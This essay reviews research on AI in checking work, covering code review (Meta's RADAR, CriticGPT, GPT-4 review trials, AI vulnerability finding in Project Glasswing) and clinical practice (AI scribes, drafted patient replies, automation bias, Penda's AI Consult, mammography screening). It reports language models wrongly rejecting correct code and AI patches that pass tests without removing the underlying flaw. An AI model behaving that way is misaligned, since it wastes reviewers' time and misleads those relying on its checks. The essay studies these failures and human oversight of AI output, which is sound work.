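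Changes handled by RADAR were later reversed a third as often as other changes, and they caused serious failures a fiftieth as often. But RADAR handles the changes least likely to go wrong, so these lower rates don't show that the AI reviews code better than people do. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk model can flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause serious failures. The other 90% of changes cause the remaining 40% of the failures. A flagged change is therefore more than 13 times as likely to cause a serious failure as an unflagged one, even if both get the same review.

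The figures do support the conclusion that Meta can relieve its reviewers of some work without an obvious rise in failures. RADAR cut the median review time by 35% compared with changes that people reviewed. Removing the safest changes may also help reviewers catch more of the errors in the rest, because errors are more common there and people miss fewer errors when errors are common. But the remaining changes are also harder to review, and people still have to read them.

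Newman and colleagues cite a mid-sized firm that told its programmers to double their output with AI. The load on reviewers doubled too, and AI review largely replaced human review.

### Falling behind or catching more

Slower reviews can mean that checking has fallen behind or that reviewers are finding more to object to. The queues at Meta, the developers who say their reviews are less thorough than they would like, and the code that skips review may all be signs that checking has fallen behind. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work. Faros AI compared its clients' periods of lowest and highest AI use and found that, in the periods of highest use, the median time in review was 441.5% higher and 31.3% more pull requests went through without any review.

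These are a vendor's before-and-after figures with no control group, but they show a weakness in studies of approval times. A pull request that nobody reviews has no approval time, so a company could review fewer of its changes without its measured approval times increasing.

Woodruff recently moved from the first view to the second. Two days before writing about the November results, Woodruff had argued that most teams flooded with AI code approve it without really reading it. The new data showed more pull requests, longer reviews and more comments, but no significant change in bug reports. Woodruff concludes that reviewers are catching the extra errors and sending them back. If errors rose in proportion to pull requests, then by the escaped-error formula, a reviewer who used to catch 60% of them would now have to catch about 71% to let the same number through.

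Worse code would also produce more comments, though, so the increase does not establish that reviewers catch a larger share of errors. Suppose a batch of changes used to contain 10 errors and now contains 14, and the reviewer still finds 60%. The reviewer now reports 8.4 errors on average instead of 6, a 40% increase, which is close to the rise in comments that Woodruff reports. But the number of errors the reviewer misses also rises, from 4 to 5.6.

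The longer reviews are also ambiguous, because elapsed time includes nights, meetings and the time the author spends revising the code. The November estimates suggest that waiting explains much of the delay, since labour spent on review grew by 43.4%, about as much as the number of lines (44%). If the two figures are comparable, reviewers put about as much effort into each line as they did before. That counts against both the claim that they have stopped reading and Woodruff's claim that they are reading harder.

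So the argument for a higher catch rate depends mostly on the bug reports. Users have to notice a bug and report it, which can take months, and many of the agents in the study are new. A count of reports also gives a misplaced button the same weight as a failure that takes a service offline. As Woodruff acknowledges, the study has no data on such failures, and companies that pay to monitor their engineers may be more disciplined than most. One engineer Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated changes, after which the company began requiring a senior colleague to approve AI code. The lack of a statistically significant result also doesn't rule out a modest increase in bugs.

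Code review in open-source software has apparently become less thorough. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after AI agents began to contribute, and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in projects without agent activity, so agents don't appear to be the cause, although developers in this second group may have used AI tools that left no trace in their projects.

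Results from public projects also depend heavily on how researchers analyse them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that pull requests written by agents received fewer reviews and less discussion than those written by people, and that projects merged the agents' pull requests several times faster. These differences reversed when the researchers made different but equally reasonable choices in the analysis.

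Code review records may be becoming less reliable. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out that some developers now inspect code while talking to the agent that writes it, and some projects have stopped accepting pull requests. The data don't capture these inspections, even when they are careful, but still count a careless click on "approve" as a review.

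## Do AI reviewers help people find more bugs?

Experiments with planted errors can measure how many errors reviewers miss, which company records can't. In the two main experiments on assisted code review, people who started from an AI-written review found roughly what the AI had found, so the review greatly helped people who were worse than the AI at spotting problems but didn't measurably help those who were about as good. Few such experiments have used current models. But AI now finds security flaws faster than people can confirm and fix them.

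### CriticGPT

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built a critic model called CriticGPT. It was an early critic, from the GPT-4 family, but the study shows in detail how such a tool changes what a reviewer catches.

To train CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. For each bug, they wrote the comment that a good reviewer would have left, and they checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then compared and rated four critiques of the altered code (three by AI, plus the contractor's own description of the bug). A "reward model" learned to predict these ratings, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, and earlier researchers had trained models to critique summaries.

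Planting bugs gave the contractors who rated critiques something definite to look for. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of an ordinary answer was better, but agreed more when they knew of a specific bug. Critic models trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

When CriticGPT reviewed an answer, a search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques, scored each by its predicted rating plus a bonus for every problem it raised, and chose the one with the highest score. A larger bonus produced longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also reported more bugs that didn't exist.

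The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and look things up. Those with AI help started with the critic's comments filled in, and could keep, edit or delete them and add their own.

Contractors working alone caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could surely outperform the models.

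The researchers tested people and critic together on natural bugs that a contractor had caught earlier.

| Reviewer | Critiques that missed nothing serious | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Many more | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Contractors caught more bugs with CriticGPT's help than they did alone, but also raised some additional false alarms. Compared with CriticGPT alone, contractors using it were more precise but did not catch more bugs. They often deleted its comments, which removed false alarms, but seldom added their own, which was the only way to catch bugs it had missed.

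At a given level of false alarms, contractors working with CriticGPT still wrote more comprehensive critiques than CriticGPT could alone at any setting of the search bonus. But raters did not clearly value the added comprehensiveness. They preferred the assisted critiques to the unaided contractors' critiques 60% of the time, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to the unaided contractors' 63% of the time.

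McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it raised a problem, contractors looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison exaggerates how much the critique helped each contractor, because the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had picked out, though picking out answers that deserve a second look is also useful.

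The critic did not help significantly with hard competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one of two solutions without running code; the other had failed the tests. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions to such hard problems, but they sampled only one critique of each solution, and the critic could not spot the resulting bugs. They used an early version of the critic without the search procedure, so a stronger critic might have helped.

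### Developers who start from an AI review

OpenAI's contractors were worse at finding bugs than its AI critic. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, who were about as good at it as the study's AI reviewer. This is the controlled study of expert developers that Yang and colleagues cite.

The researchers planted 48 issues in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. Each developer reviewed up to three programs under different conditions: with no AI review, with a review by GPT-4, or with a "complete" review that named every planted issue. The researchers wrote the complete reviews themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told developers the reviews were automatically generated. The analysis covers 24 developer reviews in each condition.

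| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers who started from them found few of the rest. They kept most of what it reported, about 7 issues per review, and added fewer than 5 of their own, whereas unaided developers found nearly 8. Their comments also clustered on the lines that the AI had marked, while unaided reviewers of the same program tended to comment on different places. If a team assigns two reviewers to each change and both start from the same AI review, they are more likely to overlook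 the same things.

The additional issues GPT-4 reported were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and the additional ones 1.6. GPT-4 also missed a bug in which a program converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16.

The complete reviews show what a much better tool might do. Developers kept nearly all of the planted issues these reviews listed, so distrust of AI did not hold them back. But they saved no time, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The time differences were not statistically significant in either direction.

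The experiment is too small to establish that GPT-4's reviews made no difference. Judging by the standard error in Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, if unaided developers find 50% of the issues, the true figure for assisted developers could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. And most of the planted issues were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation. Only 22% of the planted issues in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs were functional defects.

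Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the developer has finished their own. That should preserve the variety of unaided reviews and add whatever the AI finds, but it would not save time.

### Programmers who check AI code as they write it

Much checking happens before review, when a programmer decides whether to accept what an AI has written. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks with security pitfalls. Of the participants, 33 could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, and 14 could not. Everyone could search the web.

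| Task | Secure solutions with AI | Secure solutions without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |

Results on the remaining task, formatting a number in the language C, were mixed. The unaided group had 14 people, so each person accounts for 7 percentage points of that group's results. The overall difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant after the researchers controlled for experience (p = 0.056).

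Yet on every task, the people with AI were more confident, on average, that their solutions were secure. The AI users who trusted the assistant most tended to have the least secure code. On the file task, people with insecure solutions rated their trust in the AI at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure solutions. Of the secure solutions, 87% differed considerably from anything the AI had suggested.

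Some participants checked whether the AI's code worked, but not whether it was secure. One person received a message-signing function that worked but was insecure, wrote tests to check that it signed messages correctly, and submitted it when the tests passed. Another asked the AI to block files outside the permitted folder and accepted code that only checked the start of the file's path, which an attacker can get around.

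An AI reviewer can help with this kind of blind spot. When McAleese and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same file task, its solution had a similar flaw, which the AI reviewer CriticGPT pointed out. But CriticGPT also overstated the severity of other problems in the code, so a programmer would still have had to work out which warning mattered.

### Better reviewers, few new trials

AI reviewers have improved greatly since these experiments. The best one that Yang and colleagues tested had a 71.9% catch rate in July 2026, up from 47.7% for the best one in February. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before a change was merged, and 64.2% of those that people found only later. Human reviewers had missed the later bugs, so a reviewer who read the AI's comments and acted on them would have caught many of them.

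The AI reviewers' catch rates were up to 25.5% lower on private company code, where recognising a bug more often required knowing the rest of the project. They also did worse on large changes, which human reviewers complain about most often.

If assisted developers still find roughly what their AI finds, they should now catch many more bugs than in 2024. This prediction assumes they can still recognise which of the AI's comments are right when the bugs are subtle and the changes are large, and there is little direct evidence for it. Work from 2026, including *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, still cites Tufano and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 for AI's effect on human reviewers.

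### False alarms

An AI reviewer wastes people's time when it objects to correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether code met its requirements. They used more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and the models could not run the code. The models frequently rejected correct solutions, a tendency that Jin and Chen call overcorrection. They made more errors when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version.

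Asking the AI to explain and fix faults probably suggests that there are faults to find. Explaining a judgment usually encourages more careful reasoning, but these prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to inform it. As a remedy, Jin and Chen propose running tests on both the original code and the AI's "fixed" version. If the original passes, the AI's objection was probably unfounded.

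Newer models with different instructions can err in the other direction. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's standard tests, but 55 were classed as wrong after stricter tests and a recheck by the researchers. The reviewers could run code and were told to reject a change only if it missed a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

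Opus, the largest of the three models, rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes, whether set to low, medium or high effort. But it accepted 67% of the wrong ones at low effort and 45% at high effort. The smallest model, Haiku, rejected between 2 and 7 correct changes and accepted between 51% and 78% of the wrong ones.

Shen and colleagues count 16.7% of the Django changes that pass the standard tests as wrong. At that rate, screening by Opus at high effort would raise the share of accepted changes that are correct from 83.3% to 91.2%. But about a third of its rejections would be false alarms, because correct changes are much more common than wrong ones. That estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two false alarms.

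Opus may also have missed less than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter tests may check for something that wasn't in the original request, so some of the apparent misses could be reasonable approvals. The ability to run code and the stricter grounds for rejection probably both reduced false alarms. But the two studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't separate the causes.

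In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89% of developers who responded to AI comments on the changes they reviewed said they check whether those comments are valid. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. The other 83.4% of AI suggestions are not all false alarms, because developers can decline a correct suggestion that isn't worth the trouble, but somebody still has to read each one to decide.

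### Finding security flaws faster than people can fix them

AI has helped most with finding vulnerabilities, the bugs that attackers can exploit. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding bugs. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how the model reads a program, tests guesses about where it might fail and returns a report with a working exploit. An engineer can run the exploit to see whether the flaw is real, which provides much stronger evidence than an ordinary review comment.

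Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes a running count of the results. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

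The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, so false alarms were not the main problem at that stage. But they had reviewed only about a sixth of all findings, prioritizing the most severe, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The 94.2% also includes real bugs that maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix.

Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. In early October it had over 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, it had nearly 9,000 more possible flaws but had reviewed only a few hundred more. Only 1,862 of its reports to maintainers had been through the firms' review, and it sent the other 3,225 without that check. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remain unreported because of limited capacity.

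Maintainers then have to fix the flaws, and many of them look after widely used software with little help. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers, according to Poireault's coverage of the review, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic counted 629 patches as of the same date, which is still only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported.

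VulnCheck also questions the quality of the reports, having counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic's new scanning service leaves maintainers to do more of the validation, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Some of the rejected reports may describe real bugs that pose no security risk, but the maintainers had to investigate them to find out.

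KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures. It also points out that the ledger omits bugs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

Large companies seem to have coped better. Mosk compared technology firms that had early access to Mythos with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. Firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not rise. These firms have security teams that most open-source projects lack, so the same increase in findings is easier for them to handle. But Mosk could observe only flaws that had become public, so the data would miss any backlog of unconfirmed or unfixed flaws that companies had not disclosed.

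AI can also write fixes, but so far less reliably than it finds flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six complex vulnerabilities under varied conditions. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests without removing the underlying cause, so someone who knew the program still had to review the fix.

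*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) sets out a trial of whether AI helps people fix vulnerabilities securely, rather than find them. Participants make the repairs with or without a language model, and hidden security tests then identify patches that only appear to work. The researchers expect AI to save time but make the repairs less secure, and they expect participants to find it helpful anyway.

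## Does AI help clinicians catch errors as much as it speeds their work?

Clinicians spend much of their day writing visit notes, replies to patients' messages and reports on scans. AI can now draft all three, and the clinician is supposed to check each draft before it enters the medical record or reaches the patient. AI can also review what the clinician has written and flag possible mistakes.

Randomised trials show that AI saves clinicians a modest amount of time on notes and little or none on messages. In a simulation with planted errors, doctors missed most of the errors in AI-drafted messages. AI that reviews clinicians' own decisions reduces errors in diagnosis and treatment, but only by about 13% to 16% in the largest study, partly because clinicians do not act on many correct warnings.

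### Time saved on notes, replies and reports

An AI scribe records a visit and drafts the clinician's note. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to work as usual. Over two months, doctors with Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group. The 1.7% reduction with DAX could be due to chance.

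Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so these averages include many visits without one. If Nabla's whole saving came from the visits in which doctors used it, it cut the time per note in those visits by nearly a third. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a similar saving of 28%, or 73 seconds per visit, in more than 10,000 emergency visits. But that study was not randomised, and doctors may have turned the scribe on for the visits that suited it.

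Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* describes a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups of clinicians started using AI scribes at different times, in random order. With the scribes, clinicians spent about 22 minutes less per day on documentation, and their notes were no worse.

The savings look larger in simulations. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took up 36.3% of a simulated primary care visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one. But the visits were not significantly shorter overall, and clinicians spent additional time reviewing and editing the AI's note. A review, *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, cites a study at several sites in which clinicians using scribes spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the records system for every eight hours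 of scheduled appointments, but saw only about one more patient every two weeks.

Less is known about errors in the notes. In the trial of Nabla and DAX, doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", but they could report only the inaccuracies they noticed.

AI-drafted replies to patients have saved less time than AI-drafted notes. ZME Science's *AI could help physicians better communicate with patients* reports on a 2023 trial in which 52 primary care doctors received AI drafts either immediately or after a delay. The drafts did not significantly reduce the time doctors spent replying, and reading time rose by 21.8%, presumably because doctors had to read a draft as well as a message.

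*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 clinicians at a large New York health system. They used 19.4% of the drafts, which the software wrote for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. NYU Stern reports a median response time of 331 seconds for replies that began with a draft and 355 seconds for the rest. Averaged over all replies with an available draft, the 24-second saving falls to less than 5 seconds, and a clinician could easily lose that much time glancing at a draft and rejecting it.

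Newer research has had similar results. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 patient conversations, in which AI drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing. The researchers have not yet measured how long the editing takes, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

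AI drafts of radiology reports have done better. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* lists an experiment in which AI drafts of chest X-ray reports made radiologists faster and improved their sensitivity without lowering the reports' overall quality. Besides saving typing, a draft can mention something in the image that the radiologist would have overlooked.

### Errors in drafted messages

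PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a test by Biro and colleagues (2025) of whether doctors catch the errors in AI drafts. They asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. One had a typo in a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

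On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the errors. Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited each faulty draft without fixing the error.

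*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that clinicians in real pilots almost always had to edit a draft before sending it. But the number of edits is a poor measure of checking, because an edit may only shorten a reply or soften its tone.

Only five doctors noticed the ketoacidosis. The draft's advice about stomach viruses was reasonable for a child with a stomach virus, so to catch the error a doctor had to go back to the parent's message and think of another diagnosis. Omissions are hard to find in other kinds of work for the same reason. But most of the doctors also missed the misspelled drug, which was visible in the text.

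Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

Every doctor in the experiment worked from AI drafts, so we can't tell how many of these problems they would have missed when writing their own replies. They also knew no real patient was waiting. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error, and if errors are rarer in practice, doctors may miss a larger share of them, as radiologists did when cancers were rare.

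If doctors catch a third of the errors in AI drafts, the drafts can have up to 1.5 times as many errors as doctors' own replies without leaving patients worse off. Suppose doctors writing unaided would send 10 replies with errors in every 1,000. If 15 in every 1,000 AI drafts have errors and doctors catch 5, the same 10 reach patients. If more than 15 have errors, patients receive more faulty replies than they would without AI, even if the drafts save doctors time.

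People can check machine-written text much better than this. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Some of the difference may arise because speech recognition often produces the wrong word, which can make a sentence read oddly, while a language model's mistakes usually read smoothly. The two studies also differ in their texts, their reviewers and what they counted as an error.

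Careful checking takes time, however. According to the same review, clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a drafted note, while the software took about a minute to draft a note on a 15-minute visit.

### Wrong advice from AI

In other experiments, doctors made their own judgments, but researchers had deliberately put errors in the AI advice. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received correct suggestions, while the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite the training.

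Both groups had AI, so the gap between them combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. The trial can't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have without AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a similar experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

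| Radiologist's experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output as correct and neglect evidence against it. Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

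In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on the same scans with and without AI. On scans that the AI had wrongly marked, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 63.3% of readings without the AI's marks and 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63.3% of the time either way. Each group had 30 readings per condition, so these percentages are rough, but they show that a false alarm can lead a novice to suspect an aneurysm they would otherwise have ruled out.

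Doctors also discount good advice from AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, led by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight. A 2024 trial with 50 doctors, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, had a similar result. Doctors who could use a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors.

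A doctor who can't tell which of the AI's answers are correct will accept some wrong ones and reject some right ones.

### An AI second reader in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, see most of the patients. Penda's AI Consult checks their work during the visit. Each time the clinician completes part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescriptions, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the entries so far and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow offers optional advice. Red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then leave the decision unchanged.

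Penda considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Penda also had to make the red warnings less sensitive to gaps in the patient's history, because there were too many warnings for clinicians to act on.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly chosen half the clinicians in each clinic to receive it. Independent physicians then rated the records of a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had AI. The approximate error rates in the table follow from the study's figures for the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to avert one error.

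| Type of error | Reduction with AI | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

AI Consult, a check that runs in a few seconds, averted one treatment error in every 14 visits, but physicians still judged about half of the visits to have a treatment error.

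The physicians saw only the written record. If an alert prompted a clinician to write down a question they had already asked the patient, the visit would look better without any change in care. This may be partly why patient histories improved the most. Pairs of physicians also agreed only modestly on which visits contained errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

At first, AI Consult made little difference. Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red warning unresolved. It ran the same checks on visits by clinicians without the tool, but didn't show them the results. In both groups, the share began at 35% to 40%. Penda then made the tool faster, chose respected colleagues to promote it, coached clinicians individually and told them how their figures compared with their peers'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at 40% among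 those who didn't. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 12.7% after that.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the warnings. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with AI but hardly changed in the other group. Counting only the errors the AI caught would miss this benefit, because the count leaves out mistakes that clinicians have stopped making.

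The colours were an imperfect guide to errors. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits in which the last treatment check was red, but also in 34% of those in which it was green. Errors in the choice of tests were about as common in red visits (29%) as in green ones (31%). A clinician who took green to mean there was no error would have missed many.

A later trial at Penda tested whether AI Consult also improved patients' health and did not find a clear benefit. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed the results of 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23%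 lower with AI, but either difference could be due to chance. The plausible effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records rated the diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often when clinicians had AI. But the researchers found no significant difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Few treatments failed in either group, so the trial could have missed a small benefit to patients.

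In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she "would have missed on any other day." The study of AI Consult was far too small to measure rare, serious errors. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting modest differences in events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

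Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified 71.6% of the time.

AI models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, and a newer one would probably catch more errors. But most of these alerts were already good, and a better model can't help if clinicians don't act on a correct warning. The trial gave clinicians no extra incentive to use the tool, which may be why they didn't follow so much of its advice.

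### Reading scans for cancer

Breast screening provides some of the strongest evidence for AI as a second reader. The first radiologist to read a mammogram is detecting disease, not checking someone's work, and has no earlier argument to be persuaded by. The second reading checks the first radiologist's judgment, just as proofreading checks the written report.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, two radiologists read each scan in the control group. In the other group, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*,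 give the final results for almost 106,000 women:

| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (catch rate) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI support, the cancer detection rate rose without an increase in false alarms, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

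The last row, interval cancers, matters most to patients, but its result is less certain. These cancers appear between one screening and the next, or within two years of a woman's last one. The trial showed that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse on this measure, but the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline could be due to chance.

The catch rate also improved more than missed cancers declined. Based on the figures in the table, screening found about 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 6.4 with it. Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Some of the additional cancers probably grew so slowly that they would have been found at a later screening, or never. These cancers raise the catch rate even if they would never have appeared between screenings.

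The trial changed both who read each scan and what they saw, so we can't tell which change helped more. Sorting the scans by risk may have helped on its own, because it concentrates the cancers in the high-scoring scans, where radiologists are less likely to overlook them.

### Which way round works better

These studies suggest that AI may be more helpful in checking people's work than people are in checking AI's work. One argument for this is that when AI Consult missed an error, the patient received the care the clinician would have given anyway, whereas when the doctors in Biro's simulation missed one, the patient would have received a mistake that the AI had introduced.

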